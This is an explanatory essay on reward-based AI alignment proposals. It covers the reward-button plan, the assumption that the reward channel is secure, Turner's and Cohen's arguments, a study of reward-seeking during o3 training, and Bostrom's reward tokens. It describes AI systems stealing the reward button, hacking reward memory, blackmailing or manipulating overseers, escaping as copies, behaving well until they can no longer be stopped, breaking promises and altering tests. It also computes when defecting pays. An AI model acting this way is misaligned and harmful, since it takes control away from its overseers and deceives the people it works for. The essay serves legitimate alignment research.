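# Security of the reward channel and resistance to human manipulation as assumptions in reward-based alignment proposals

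## Reward-based proposals and the security assumption

Alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) try to do what its developers intend. Reward-based alignment proposals aim to get useful, obedient work out of a powerful AI by making it want a reward that humans hand out. This is less ambitious than giving the AI good intentions, because the AI need not care about people or the task, so long as it cares about the reward and humans give the reward only for work they approve of. In the simplest version, humans press a physical reward button on a wall to send the AI its reward when it has done as they asked.

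An AI that wants the reward has no reason of its own to get it honestly. It could instead steal the reward button, rewrite the software behind it, or threaten the person who presses it. Reward-based proposals therefore also need the security assumption, which is that the AI has no feasible way to get its reward except by doing what the humans ask.

Steven Byrnes (2025) sets out one of the most explicit versions of such a plan in *Reward button alignment*, though he calls it "a terrible plan" and would discard the whole line of thinking. He studies it because he expects other people to try it, and he wants to know how far it could go before it failed and exactly what would go wrong. He also thinks the plan seems a little less hopeless as one stage of a longer plan than on its own, and that it helps clarify some current disputes about alignment.

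### How a reward shapes an agent

The plan uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) defines it as learning what to do so as to maximize a numerical reward. The learner is not told which actions are right, so it has to try them to find out which ones produce reward. The reward may come long after the action that led to it.

The agent, the part of the system that learns and chooses, repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. After each action, the world returns a new situation and a single number, the reward. The reward function is whatever produces that number, and it may be a few lines of code, a learned model or a physical device. For a chess program, it can be as short as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Byrnes explains in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that humans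 have something similar in their innate drives, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.

Rewards add up over an episode, a stretch of activity such as one game of chess, after which the count restarts. If an episode brings the rewards r₁, r₂, … rₙ, the agent's objective is to maximize the expected total G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. Most of that total usually lies in the future, so the agent estimates it with a value function, V(s), which gives the total the agent expects to collect from situation s onwards. A chess position earns no reward in itself but can have a high value because wins tend to follow from it. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary because values are only predictions of reward, but the agent uses values to choose its actions.

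An agent learns its value function by correcting each estimate towards what actually happened next. A common rule, temporal difference learning, makes the correction

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the situation that followed, r is the reward that came with it, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose that the sight of a hand on the reward button always comes just before a reward of 10, that the episode then ends, and that α is 0.5. The value of that sight climbs from 0 to 5 after the first press, to 7.5 after the second and to 8.75 after the third. With more repetitions the value spreads backwards, to whatever reliably happens before the hand reaches the button.

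Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier event was responsible for a reward, and it can be hard. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of an owner who comes home to a mess and says "bad dog". The dog has to guess which of the day's actions the owner meant. The problem is about as easy as it could be when the agent sees a button pressed a moment before the reward arrives.

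A model-free agent learns only by trial and error, repeating behaviour that was rewarded and dropping the rest. Nothing in its training pushes it towards theft until it first steals the button by chance. A model-based agent also learns a model of the world, which lets it predict where plans would lead and compare them before acting. It can therefore plan and carry out the theft without having tried it before. Byrnes illustrates this with a restaurant. One delicious meal is enough to make a person work out how to return, including making a reservation and finding a bus route around roadworks, even though that particular bus ride was never rewarded.

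An agent of this second type judges a plan using its value function, because no reward has arrived yet. If the plan turns out badly according to the reward function, the value function is corrected afterwards, which improves the agent's next choice. That is good enough for most mistakes, but Byrnes points out in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the correction comes too late once an agent has smuggled out a copy of itself or edited its own reward function.

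### The reward button, step by step

Byrnes is concerned with what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), which *My AGI safety research* (2025) describes as a not-yet-invented variation on "actor-critic model-based" reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic system, one component chooses actions and another, called the critic or value function, estimates how good they are. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes argues that the large language models behind today's chatbots mostly fall outside this class because imitation of human-written text shapes most of what they do. The difference is a matter of degree, since developers also train those models by reinforcement, and he adds that plenty of researchers and companies are now trying to build systems that do belong to this class.

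The programmers of such a machine can use any code they like as the reward function. Byrnes supposes that they connect the reward function to a button. He compares the reward throughout to an addictive drug, which a person or animal wants more of after a few doses.

The AI must first learn about the world, perhaps from YouTube videos in a closed-off training environment, so that it understands its surroundings well before anyone presses the button. The developers then deal with rival sources of motivation, so that nothing competes with the button. An agent built with a curiosity drive, for instance, gets some reward from novelty, which could outweigh the reward from the button. The developers can make such drives much weaker than the button or switch them off, and can also reset the value function to zero. Byrnes likens the result to clinical depression, because everything the AI used to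 find appealing has lost its appeal.

The developers then give the AI a video feed of the button and press it a few times. The presses change the AI's value function, and the video gives it a visible event to credit for the reward. Telling the AI about the button would not be enough, just as people do not become addicted to a drug by hearing that it exists. The developers then need to build a reputation for keeping their word. They announce conditions for a press and press the button when the AI meets them, until it has good reason to expect that they will do so again.

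With all this in place, they can start offering to press the button if the AI does a particular task. They do not have to train each task separately, because an AI that understands English can plan towards a promised press the first time it hears the terms. A dog learning to walk on its hind legs needs many small rewards along the way, because nobody can explain the deal to it. Saying that the AI "wants" a press means that it favours plans that its model of the world predicts will end in one. Whether training would produce that want, rather than a similar one, is a separate question, to which Byrnes gives a qualified yes.

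In his main example, the developers give the AI a bank account holding $100,000 of seed capital and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from it. They will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing, to look for law-breaking and other foul play, and they alone decide what counts as foul play. If the AI is unsure, it is better off asking in advance.

The scheme is attractive because it demands little of the humans. They ask for a ten-thousandfold return and don't need to understand how the AI achieves it. Competent lawyers and accountants can do the checking, and the main test of success is whether the bank pays out. Many tasks have no such test, including alignment research, where experts disagree about which results are any good.

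Byrnes's example also depends on the assumption that the AI cannot yet brainwash him, steal his button, kidnap his children, or send a copy of itself around the internet to gather the power to do those things later. He concedes that this is "rather implausible" for an AI that can make a billion dollars unaided, unless the developers have taken special precautions, and he offers to substitute a less ambitious project, such as a successful app.

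That parenthetical concession is important. To turn $100,000 into $1 billion, an AI would have to persuade investors and customers, direct employees or contractors, write software and move large sums without constant supervision. Stealing the button would take much the same abilities, along with the money. So the more valuable the work that humans ask for, the harder it is to believe that the AI can get its reward only by doing that work. Asking for an app instead of $1 billion makes the security assumption easier to accept, but it also removes much of the reason for the plan.

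### Five claims in one assumption

Byrnes thinks that getting an AI to want a button press is a comparatively easy problem. In explaining why, he writes that he is "assuming sufficiently good security around the reward button and human-manipulation", good enough that the AI has no feasible "out-of-the-box strategies". These are plans to obtain the reward outside the intended rules, by theft, hacking, coercion, escape or manipulation.

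The reward channel includes all the people, screens, buttons, wires, code and memory between a human judgement and the number that reaches the AI. Securing a door with a lock is very different from making a person resistant to blackmail, and evidence for either kind of security is not evidence for the other. The claim that the whole channel is secure therefore consists of five smaller claims, which someone assessing a proposal can judge separately.

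- The AI cannot press or steal the button. This is a claim about physical access to one object, whether by a robot, a break-in or an accomplice.
- The AI cannot alter the code or memory behind the button. A press matters only because a signal ends up as a number in a computer, and an agent that can write the number itself has no further use for the button.
- The AI cannot build a substitute, such as a second button that delivers the same reward.
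- The AI cannot manipulate or coerce the people who decide on the press. Bribes, threats, lies about finished work and slow persuasion all belong here.
- The AI cannot send out copies of itself to gain power for later use.

Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the rewarded task. It is called feedback tampering when the change works through the people whose judgements set the reward. Feedback tampering is easy to overlook in a plan centred on a button, so Byrnes suggests putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of the description of what is rewarded. "The supervisor presses the 'approve' button" brings to mind pleasant ways of earning approval, such as being helpful. With the added words, taking the supervisor's children hostage becomes an obvious option too.

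The claim about substitutes depends partly on the claim about code and memory. A look-alike button delivers no reward, and Byrnes argues in the discussion under his post that an AI that went after one would be disappointed and soon learn that only the real button counts. But a home-made button becomes a threat if the AI can wire it to its own reward channel. Byrnes would prevent this by keeping the AI away from its source code and the channel, though he says this defence would not last against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

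An AI that seizes the reward button will presumably press it, and the people in charge will see rewards that they never gave. But a copy that has escaped onto the internet may bring the original no reward for months, and the original can meanwhile keep doing honest work for rewards that humans choose to give. Good behaviour and an untouched button are therefore weak evidence that no copy has escaped. Even in a variant of the plan where the humans hide the button from the AI, Byrnes expects it to try to get a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy could aggressively gain power.

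The plan is safe only if all five claims hold. If each had a 95% chance of being true and the chances were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 77% (0.95⁵). Failures would probably cluster, because an AI clever enough to rewrite its own memory is likely to be good at escaping as well. Clustering makes the joint chance somewhat better than 77%, but it also means that if one defence fails, the others are likely to fail too.

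Whether stealing the reward is "feasible", and so whether the channel is secure, depends on the AI's abilities and the tools it can reach at a given time. "Not feasible" can also be read more weakly, to mean that the AI could steal the reward but would expect to do better by doing the work.

Plans can assume that the reward channel is secure without saying so, because the standard theory of reinforcement learning already assumes it. Sutton and Barto always place the computation of the reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may know exactly how its rewards are computed, but it cannot change the computation. In a textbook, this is a sensible convention about where to draw the line between an agent and its environment. In a working system, the reward function is a program on some computer, and whether the agent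 can reach it depends on passwords, permissions and bugs. Applying the convention to a powerful AI therefore means assuming that the AI cannot tamper with its reward function, a factual claim that the convention does not support.

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that combines measurements of the world according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Byrnes replies that the AI could take the user's step tracker and attach it to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. To correct errors in the reward function, Silver and Sutton propose that users report how satisfied they are and that the function adapt to those reports. But an AI that can threaten the user can also dictate the reports, so they need the same security as the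 reward function they are meant to correct.

### Why an author may assume it anyway

The assumption is a strong one, and Byrnes makes it in order to study one question at a time. He wants to know whether developers could make an AI want something they chose. He thinks they could if it were a button press, because a press is a conspicuous event that comes immediately before the reward, unlike "a desire to be helpful", which has no such marker. If the AI were also free to discover new technology and new tricks, its strategies would shift as it learned, and it would be hard to tell whether a failure came from its motivation or from poor security. Assuming security is fair in an argument of this sort, provided that the conclusion stays conditional. Byrnes concludes only that the AI will want the press and work for it if the channel is secure. His main concern is AIs that can brainwash people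 and seize buttons, which he calls a much harder problem.

Someone who proposes to build the system cannot use this justification, since a real AI will not disregard weaknesses in security. A builder has to argue that the assumption is true, and for weak systems it often is. Byrnes retells the case of a graduate student who used an evolutionary algorithm to breed programs for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One program began requesting moves very far away, which crashed its opponent and gave it the win by default. This was an out-of-the-box strategy, but it was harmless. The program had no model of a world beyond the board, and programmers in that position can patch each exploit as it appears until the training works.

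Reinforcement learning has relied for decades on this arrangement, in which the agent has bad aims but can't act on them outside a narrow setting. That record supports the security assumption for agents confined to such settings, but offers little support for it when an agent has a bank account and a year to act. The programmers then lose the advantage of moving last, because the agent can foresee their patch and plan around it.

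Another argument is that the assumption may need to hold only for a while. An AI controlled by a reward button could earn a great deal of money before the arrangement failed, or could help find something better in the meantime. Alex Mallen makes a similar argument in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). He focuses on unintended desires that take little to satisfy, especially those of a reward-seeker, an AI that aims to score well on whatever process rewards it. He argues that developers should consider giving such an AI the high score it wants for as long as they do not catch it behaving dangerously. Mallen would thus have developers almost fully satisfy a desire that training produced by accident, whereas the developers Byrnes describes create a desire deliberately and ration what satisfies it.

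Mallen compares an AI to a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog more obedient when the trainer controls the food, but less obedient when the trainer cannot see the dog or when spilled food is within reach. A well-fed dog has less reason to go after the spilled food. Mallen does not claim that feeding works forever, because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control. His central case is an AI that "can't yet plausibly disempower developers".

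Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) similarly proposes deliberately cultivating a desire for high scores. The thought is that flawed training will teach an AI to chase something, and that a desire developers can satisfy at will is safer than a desire for power. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for AIs that would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. If such an AI turned out to have bad aims, its developers could pay it not to rebel. The security assumption here is that the AI would consider a modest payment much more likely than a successful rebellion. Both plans are more careful than a simple reward button, and both papers discuss their limits openly, but each still works only if the AI's alternatives are poor.

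If the security assumption holds only for a limited time, developers need a way to tell when it will stop holding. With present-day agents, developers watch for bad behaviour, and when they see it they switch the system off and change it. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently good planner will treat this response as an obstacle and behave well until developers can no longer stop it. If he is right, the AI's behaviour might give no warning that the assumption is about to fail. Developers who rely on the assumption for a limited time therefore need some measure of what the AI could do to the reward channel if it tried, which a record of good behaviour does not provide.

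## Finding out what the AI would want from the reward

The security a reward-based plan needs depends on what the AI wants. Suppose that an AI puts some trash in a bin, a human sees this and presses the reward button, and the number 10 appears in the computer's memory. If this happens every time, the AI could come to want the trash put away, a human to press the button, the button to go down by any means, or the number in memory to be large. All four aims produce the same behaviour until the AI finds a way to cause one of these events without the others.

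| What the AI wants | A choice that would reveal it | Attacks it motivates |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | Does the task even when no reward will follow | None to get the reward, but perhaps seizing the button to stop humans from retraining it |
| A human pressing the button | Turns down a robot that could press instead | Lies, bribes, threats, drugging or brainwashing |
| The button being pressed by any means | Accepts the robot, but has no use for an edited memory | Theft, break-ins, accomplices, removing anyone who might interfere |
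| The reward number in memory | Would cut the button's wire if it could write the number itself | Hacking the reward function or the memory, then guarding the computer |

A vault around the button would hinder an AI that wants the button pressed by any means. It would be much less effective against an AI that wants a human to press the button, because that AI would try to manipulate whoever holds the key. An AI that wants the number could ignore the vault and attack the computer. Sending out copies of itself could serve any of these aims, because a copy with money and power can help with almost any goal.

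Developers could try to learn the AI's aim by offering it the choices in the middle column. But an AI that recognises the offer as a test can pick whatever the testers hope to see. It therefore helps to work out in advance which aim a given kind of training would produce.

### What a few button presses would teach

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes expects his plan to produce an AI that wants a human to press the button, because it sees a press just before each reward. He distinguishes this from wanting reward itself, just as a hungry person wants food rather than the reward that eating produces in the brain. He thinks the AI would probably not want reward for its own sake in his set-up, though he does not rule it out.

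He is less sure whether the AI would want a human to press the button. If it gained power, it might force people to press the button over and over, drug them until they wanted to, or have a robot press it instead. It might also build more buttons and wire them to itself. The AI would have to extrapolate to choose among these plans, because rewards correct its value function only after it acts. If it has only seen humans press the button, its experience doesn't determine how it will value a press by a robot.

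Byrnes relies on later corrections to remove odd aims, as when an AI goes after a look-alike button and gets nothing for it. But corrections would not remove an interest in shortcuts, because shortcuts do deliver the reward. An AI that had a robot press the button, or wrote the number into memory, would learn to value that shortcut more. Good security could prevent the AI from ever getting reward this way, but a single success could change what it wants. The AI might also foresee this change and avoid it, as people avoid a drug they expect to become addicted to. Byrnes gives such avoidance as one reason the AI's choices are hard to predict.

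Readers of his post doubted that the aim would stay so simple. One pointed out that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or want an even better one. Byrnes attributes the wish to stop to people's other drives, which the developers in his proposal would have switched off beforehand. Another reader asked about the things an AI learns to value because they help it get the button pressed, such as useful knowledge or resources. An AI that reflected on its values might decide to keep those as well. Switching off the other drives would not prevent this, because the button training itself would create these values.

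### Turner's case against reward as the aim

The trash example comes from Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which uses it to argue that reward does not generally become what a trained agent wants. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over the finished task when it can have only one. To avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward", he uses the term "cognition-updater", because reward changes the network that produced the behaviour.

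The human presses the button just after the agent has dealt with trash. The active parts of the agent's network are then rules such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it", and the update strengthens those rules. It doesn't strengthen any rules about the button, because none were active. Later the agent may learn how the button works and realise that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has never reinforced thoughts about obtaining reward. The agent can also predict that pressing the button would make it press again, until it no longer put trash away, so an agent that cares about the trash would leave the button alone.

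Turner also answers two common arguments for the opposite view. The first is based on theorems guaranteeing that some learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. He replies that these theorems require conditions that fail in the real world. An AI that tried every action at least once, for instance, would quickly destroy itself. The second argument is that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, training also favours agents that head for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things.

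A note Turner added in 2023 restricts his argument to model-free methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from its rewards. He also grants that an agent that happened to hit the button early in training would become more likely to hit it again, so he would keep the button out of reach until the agent could predict the effects of pressing it. His argument therefore also depends on a secure button, at least until then. Even an agent that cares only about trash may have a reason to take the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the AI would probably want control of it to prevent unwelcome changes to its values.

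Byrnes thinks he and Turner are both right. Turner denies that an AI trained with a reward button will inevitably want it pressed, while Byrnes claims that developers can make an AI want this if they follow his instructions. Byrnes also has model-based agents in mind, and his developers deliberately show the agent each press, whereas the agent in Turner's example is paying attention to the trash. If both accounts are correct, someone judging a proposal should ask what the AI perceives just before each reward, because designers partly control this.

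Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. In a later post on his website, TurnTrout, he withdraws an argument that a new agent could not start out with thoughts about reward, because it would not yet know what reward was. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on text about reward, including many descriptions of AIs that seek it, so it may already have such thoughts to reinforce.

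He says that to prove him wrong, someone would have to publish a result in which a system trained by standard methods chooses reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tries to influence the reward signal itself. A program that passes a test because the AI wrote the expected answers into it would not count, because the AI has earned the reward in an unintended way but left the reward process alone.

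### Hiding the button

If seeing the reward button pressed makes the AI want it pressed, developers might hide the press. Byrnes describes an AI that writes emails. When it clicks "send", the developers sometimes pause it, read the email, choose a score and restart it with the reward going straight into its software. From the AI's point of view, the reward comes with the act of sending. It doesn't see anyone press a button or look disapproving, so credit assignment can't attach value to the button. The hope is that writing a good email will come to feel satisfying in itself, as swallowing food does to a hungry person.

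Byrnes also rejects this plan, and explains why in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an outsider could observe, which is the AI's outputs and the state of the world. Almost all reward functions in use today are behaviorist, including those based on human ratings. The people who score the email can read its text but not the AI's reasons for writing it. They can penalise a lie only when they catch it, so the AI gets the same rewards as it would if the rule were "don't get caught lying".

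A made-up example shows how training could separate the two rules. Suppose humans catch 90% of the AI's lies, and each lie brings a reward of −10 if caught and +5 if missed. The average lie brings −8.5 (0.9 × −10 + 0.1 × 5), so a blanket rule against lying predicts rewards fairly well. But if the AI can tell in advance which lies people will miss, a value function that assigns +5 to those lies predicts better, and learning moves the estimates that way. The AI then values seeming to do good work, which gives it a motive to deceive the people who control it even though it has never seen the button.

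Whatever the AI's aim, the worst plan Byrnes considers again involves an escaped copy of the AI. The copy could run extra experiments or hire ghostwriters if the AI wants to write an excellent scientific paper, or blackmail the laboratory's staff if it wants high scores.

One proposed remedy is to stage fake opportunities for wrongdoing and punish the AI when it takes them. Byrnes compares the AI to a prisoner whom the guards have caught escaping several times. If a riot later leaves the gate open and the guards dead, the prisoner will walk out rather than wait for the police. The punishments taught him which escapes fail, but he still wants to escape. One objection to Byrnes's view is that learning systems tend to learn simple rules, and "follow the rules" is simpler than the same rule with an exception. Byrnes answers that existing systems readily learn exceptions that earn reward, such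 as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

His argument is weaker where the AI cannot predict what people will catch. In the example above, an AI that could not tell which lies would be caught would do best never to lie, so its rewards would give it no reason to add an exception. It might then dislike lying or only fear being caught, depending on how it generalised. Better checking therefore helps, but it helps less as the AI gets better at anticipating the checks.

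Byrnes wrote mainly about brain-like AGI. He expected the argument to apply to language models too if reinforcement learning came to supply most of their competence, which he did not think it did in 2025. He also allows that rewarding the AI partly for what happens inside it might avoid the problem. A curiosity drive already does this in a simple way, though he thinks it makes alignment harder. He believes human social and moral instincts rely on something similar.

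### The box and the camera

A different argument starts from an agent that reasons well about what determines its reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The number is assumed to be always right, which removes the usual worry that humans will reward the wrong things.

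The agent has to work out for itself what produces its rewards. Programmers can give it the rules of chess, but nobody has a program for the real world, as Cohen observes in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview about the paper. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen so far. Its reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. More data of the same kind cannot help the agent choose between them, because the two numbers have always agreed.

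The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees by making the two differ. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter suggest that it could put a piece of paper with another number on it between the box and the camera. The agent would then receive the number on the paper, which would rule out the box explanation, and it would from then on try to make the camera see a 1 for as long as possible. A similar ambiguity arises when humans give the rewards. They may intend a large reward to mean that the world is in good shape, but the agent can suppose that the sending of the reward itself pleased them, and according to Cohen and colleagues "no observation can refute that".

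The test can be worth making even if the agent thinks the camera explanation unlikely. Suppose that the box shows 0.7, that the paper shows a 1, and that trying out the paper distracts the agent enough to lower the box's number by 0.1 for one step. If the camera's number is what counts, the agent gains 0.3 at every step from then on. If it gives that explanation a probability p and has N steps left, its expected gain from the test is

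0.3pN − 0.1(1 − p)

With p at only 1% and 1,000 steps left, the gain is about 2.9. With fewer than 33 steps left, the gain is negative, so the agent would do better to leave the camera alone.

The full argument has six premises, which Cohen restates and defends in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plainer words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its world works.
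2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and probably acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It is unlikely to have a strong built-in bias against explanations like the camera one.
4. The agent can run a test to separate the explanations, and the test costs little whichever is true.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably manage it.
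6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four premises give the agent a reason to interfere with its reward. According to the last two, it can probably succeed, even if humans resist. The security assumption is that it can't, either because no action available to it would capture the reward or because humans can defeat any attempt. The argument therefore does not show that the security assumption is false. But if the first four premises hold and the channel is secure, the agent would still interfere if it could, so safety depends entirely on preventing interference. Cohen accepts that security is possible in some settings. He thinks developers could probably rule out interference by tightly confining an AI and its operator together for an episode, but he expects few to make the effort.

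The most basic objection is that a good agent need not form hypotheses about reward at all. Cohen grants that a chess program might simply try to win at chess, but he replies with the example of an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the early rounds of each game to find out what brings reward and the later ones to obtain it. He argues that an agent that has learned this method would consider it elsewhere and find that it works there too. The example shows that a versatile agent must be able to pursue reward deliberately, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would do so in a familiar job, where it may already have settled habits and aims. Turner concedes part of the point in his 2022 essay. He writes that varied training may reinforce thoughts about reward because they are useful in every task, while skills specific to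 one task help only with that task.

Cohen himself describes agents for which other premises fail. A program that has seen only chessboards would be strongly biased towards the explanation that winning brings reward, since the alternative requires it to imagine a whole world with a computer in it. He expects this protection to disappear in agents that do economically useful work, because many of them will start with a model of the real world. The premise about rational learning might fail for an agent that stays close to imitating people. An agent that cares only about the near future might find the test not worth running, as in the calculation above.

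The agent also can't run the test if it stops seeing its rewards and knows it, but this would not make it want only what the box measures. Cohen expects it to hedge by putting a 1 in front of the camera and guarding it, while also working to raise the number on the box. He doubts that such exceptions will be common enough to rely on. Using deliberately optimistic estimates, he gives a 10% chance that every agent capable of taking over the world and built by developers who ignore his argument would happen to break at least one premise.

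### What happened during o3's training

Language models now provide some evidence of how reward training affects an AI's aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether models do what their developers want or what the grader, the automated process that scores their work in training, would score highly. The two usually coincide, so the researchers had to make models believe that they conflicted.

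Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because models can recognise such a statement as a test. One model said that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. The researchers instead trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which described what the grader and another party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it. They made two copies of every model. One learned, for example, that the grader liked single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership liked double ones, and the other learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs with single quotation marks, the measure is

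gap = R(grader wants single, leadership double) − R(grader wants double, leadership single)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The study needed opposed preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else likes it too. For the main comparisons, the researchers converted the shares to log-odds, a scale that doesn't make changes near 0% or 100% look artificially small.

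To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The unmodified model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think the training had not fully overcome this.

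They then studied four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from early to late in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European Union laws in pairs. To cover six pairs, three features of coding style and both directions of each preference, they trained 36 separate copies of each snapshot. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader, whichever party it was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems but uneven on longer programming exercises.

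The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. When the late snapshot believed the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When it believed the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The early snapshot's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

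The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks did not make it much more dishonest, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest. This still suggests that the model's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks and that had learned to pass by altering the tests. On the choice between two ways of building a list in Python, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version Redwood had trained. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

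These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what its grader rewards, at the expense of what its developers want. But the evidence for this shift during ordinary training comes from a single run, and mostly from short tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers looked for other explanations of the shift, such as later snapshots absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for it.

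The experiments show much less about which attacks a model would attempt. They help distinguish an AI that wants what its developers want from one that follows its grader, but not an AI that wants approval from one that wants a number in memory. The results also do not meet Turner's test for a reward optimizer, because the models had to choose between ways of doing a task and were never offered a reward without the task. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure also does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining. The second kind of model would have no reason to please the grader once the grader could no longer affect that goal.

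The period over which the AI wants a high score also matters. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an AI that wants the best score for each action would normally behave like one that wants the most reward over a whole episode. But it might be less likely to attempt a takeover, because it would not accept a lower score on its current action to gain more later in the episode.

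## Calculating whether cooperation pays the AI better than seizure

An AI that could steal its reward may still choose to earn it if theft seems more likely to leave it with nothing. The security assumption then needs to hold only in its weaker form, in which theft is possible but has a worse expected outcome for the AI than cooperation. How much worse depends on how reliably people give the promised reward, as well as on how secure the reward channel is, because an AI that does its work might still not receive the reward.

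### Bostrom's reward tokens

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a bargain in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *Reward button alignment* quotes at length. He begins with an AI whose final goal is that nobody ever presses a certain red button in a bunker. The AI dislikes the press itself, not its effects, so the button could be a lump of Play-Doh. For the bargain to work, the AI only has to believe that someone is less likely to press the button if the AI serves its owners than if it rebels.

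Bostrom then replaces the button with "cryptographic reward tokens", which are secret numbers that each serve as the key to a cipher. The designers generate the numbers before they create the AI, and they design it to want them. Humans store the numbers securely and hand them out at a steady rate while the AI cooperates. If the AI tries to seize the numbers, the humans destroy them. An AI with access to its own memory can easily write a larger reward there, but it can't write down a key that it doesn't know. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, the tokens are meant to stop the AI from wireheading, or stimulating its own reward signal instead of earning the reward.

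Bostrom also gives the AI a bounded utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it, and a bounded one has a maximum, here 1. The first token gives the AI 99% of that maximum, the second gives it 99% of the remainder, and so on. Two tokens bring its utility to 0.9999, so it has very little to gain from hoarding more tokens.

He claims that such an AI would always cooperate if it believed that defecting carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carried less than 1%. "Defecting" means doing anything other than its best for its owners, including stealing the keys. A weak lock would therefore be enough, provided that one theft in fifty failed.

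To check the claim, suppose that losing a token ends the stream. Cooperating gives the AI at least a 99% chance of a token worth 0.99, so its expected utility is at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Defecting leaves it with nothing at least 2% of the time. Even if a successful theft brought it every token, its expected utility would be at most 0.98, so it cooperates.

Now suppose the humans are less dependable, so the AI has a 3% chance of doing its work and getting no token. Cooperation is then worth at most 0.97. Theft is worth at least 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, even if it yields only one token, so the AI steals although the lock is as strong as before.

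These figures are limits, and they leave out most of the later tokens. An AI that kept cooperating at a 1% risk per token would expect about 0.99 in total, or 0.01 more than from theft. That advantage disappears once the risk of going unpaid reaches about 1.98%. For this AI, reducing the humans' failure rate by one percentage point helps about as much as raising the thief's failure rate by one point. A laboratory that misses one payment in thirty would do better to spend its money on paying reliably than on a better vault. Bostrom's condition must also hold at every moment, since an AI that can wait will steal when security is weakest.

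The case for cooperation depends on the steep fall in value from one token to the next. Suppose the AI values every token equally, each payment carries a 1% risk of ending the stream, and a successful theft secures all the tokens at once. By stealing, the AI would take a risk only once instead of at every payment.

| What the AI wants | Risk in cooperating, per token | Expected value of cooperating | Expected value of defecting, at 2% risk | Choice |
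|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of steeply falling value | 1% | At least 0.9801 | At most 0.98 | Cooperates |
| Tokens of steeply falling value | 3% | At most 0.97 | At least 0.9702 | Defects |
| 3 equal tokens | 1% | 2.9404 tokens | 2.94 tokens | Cooperates |
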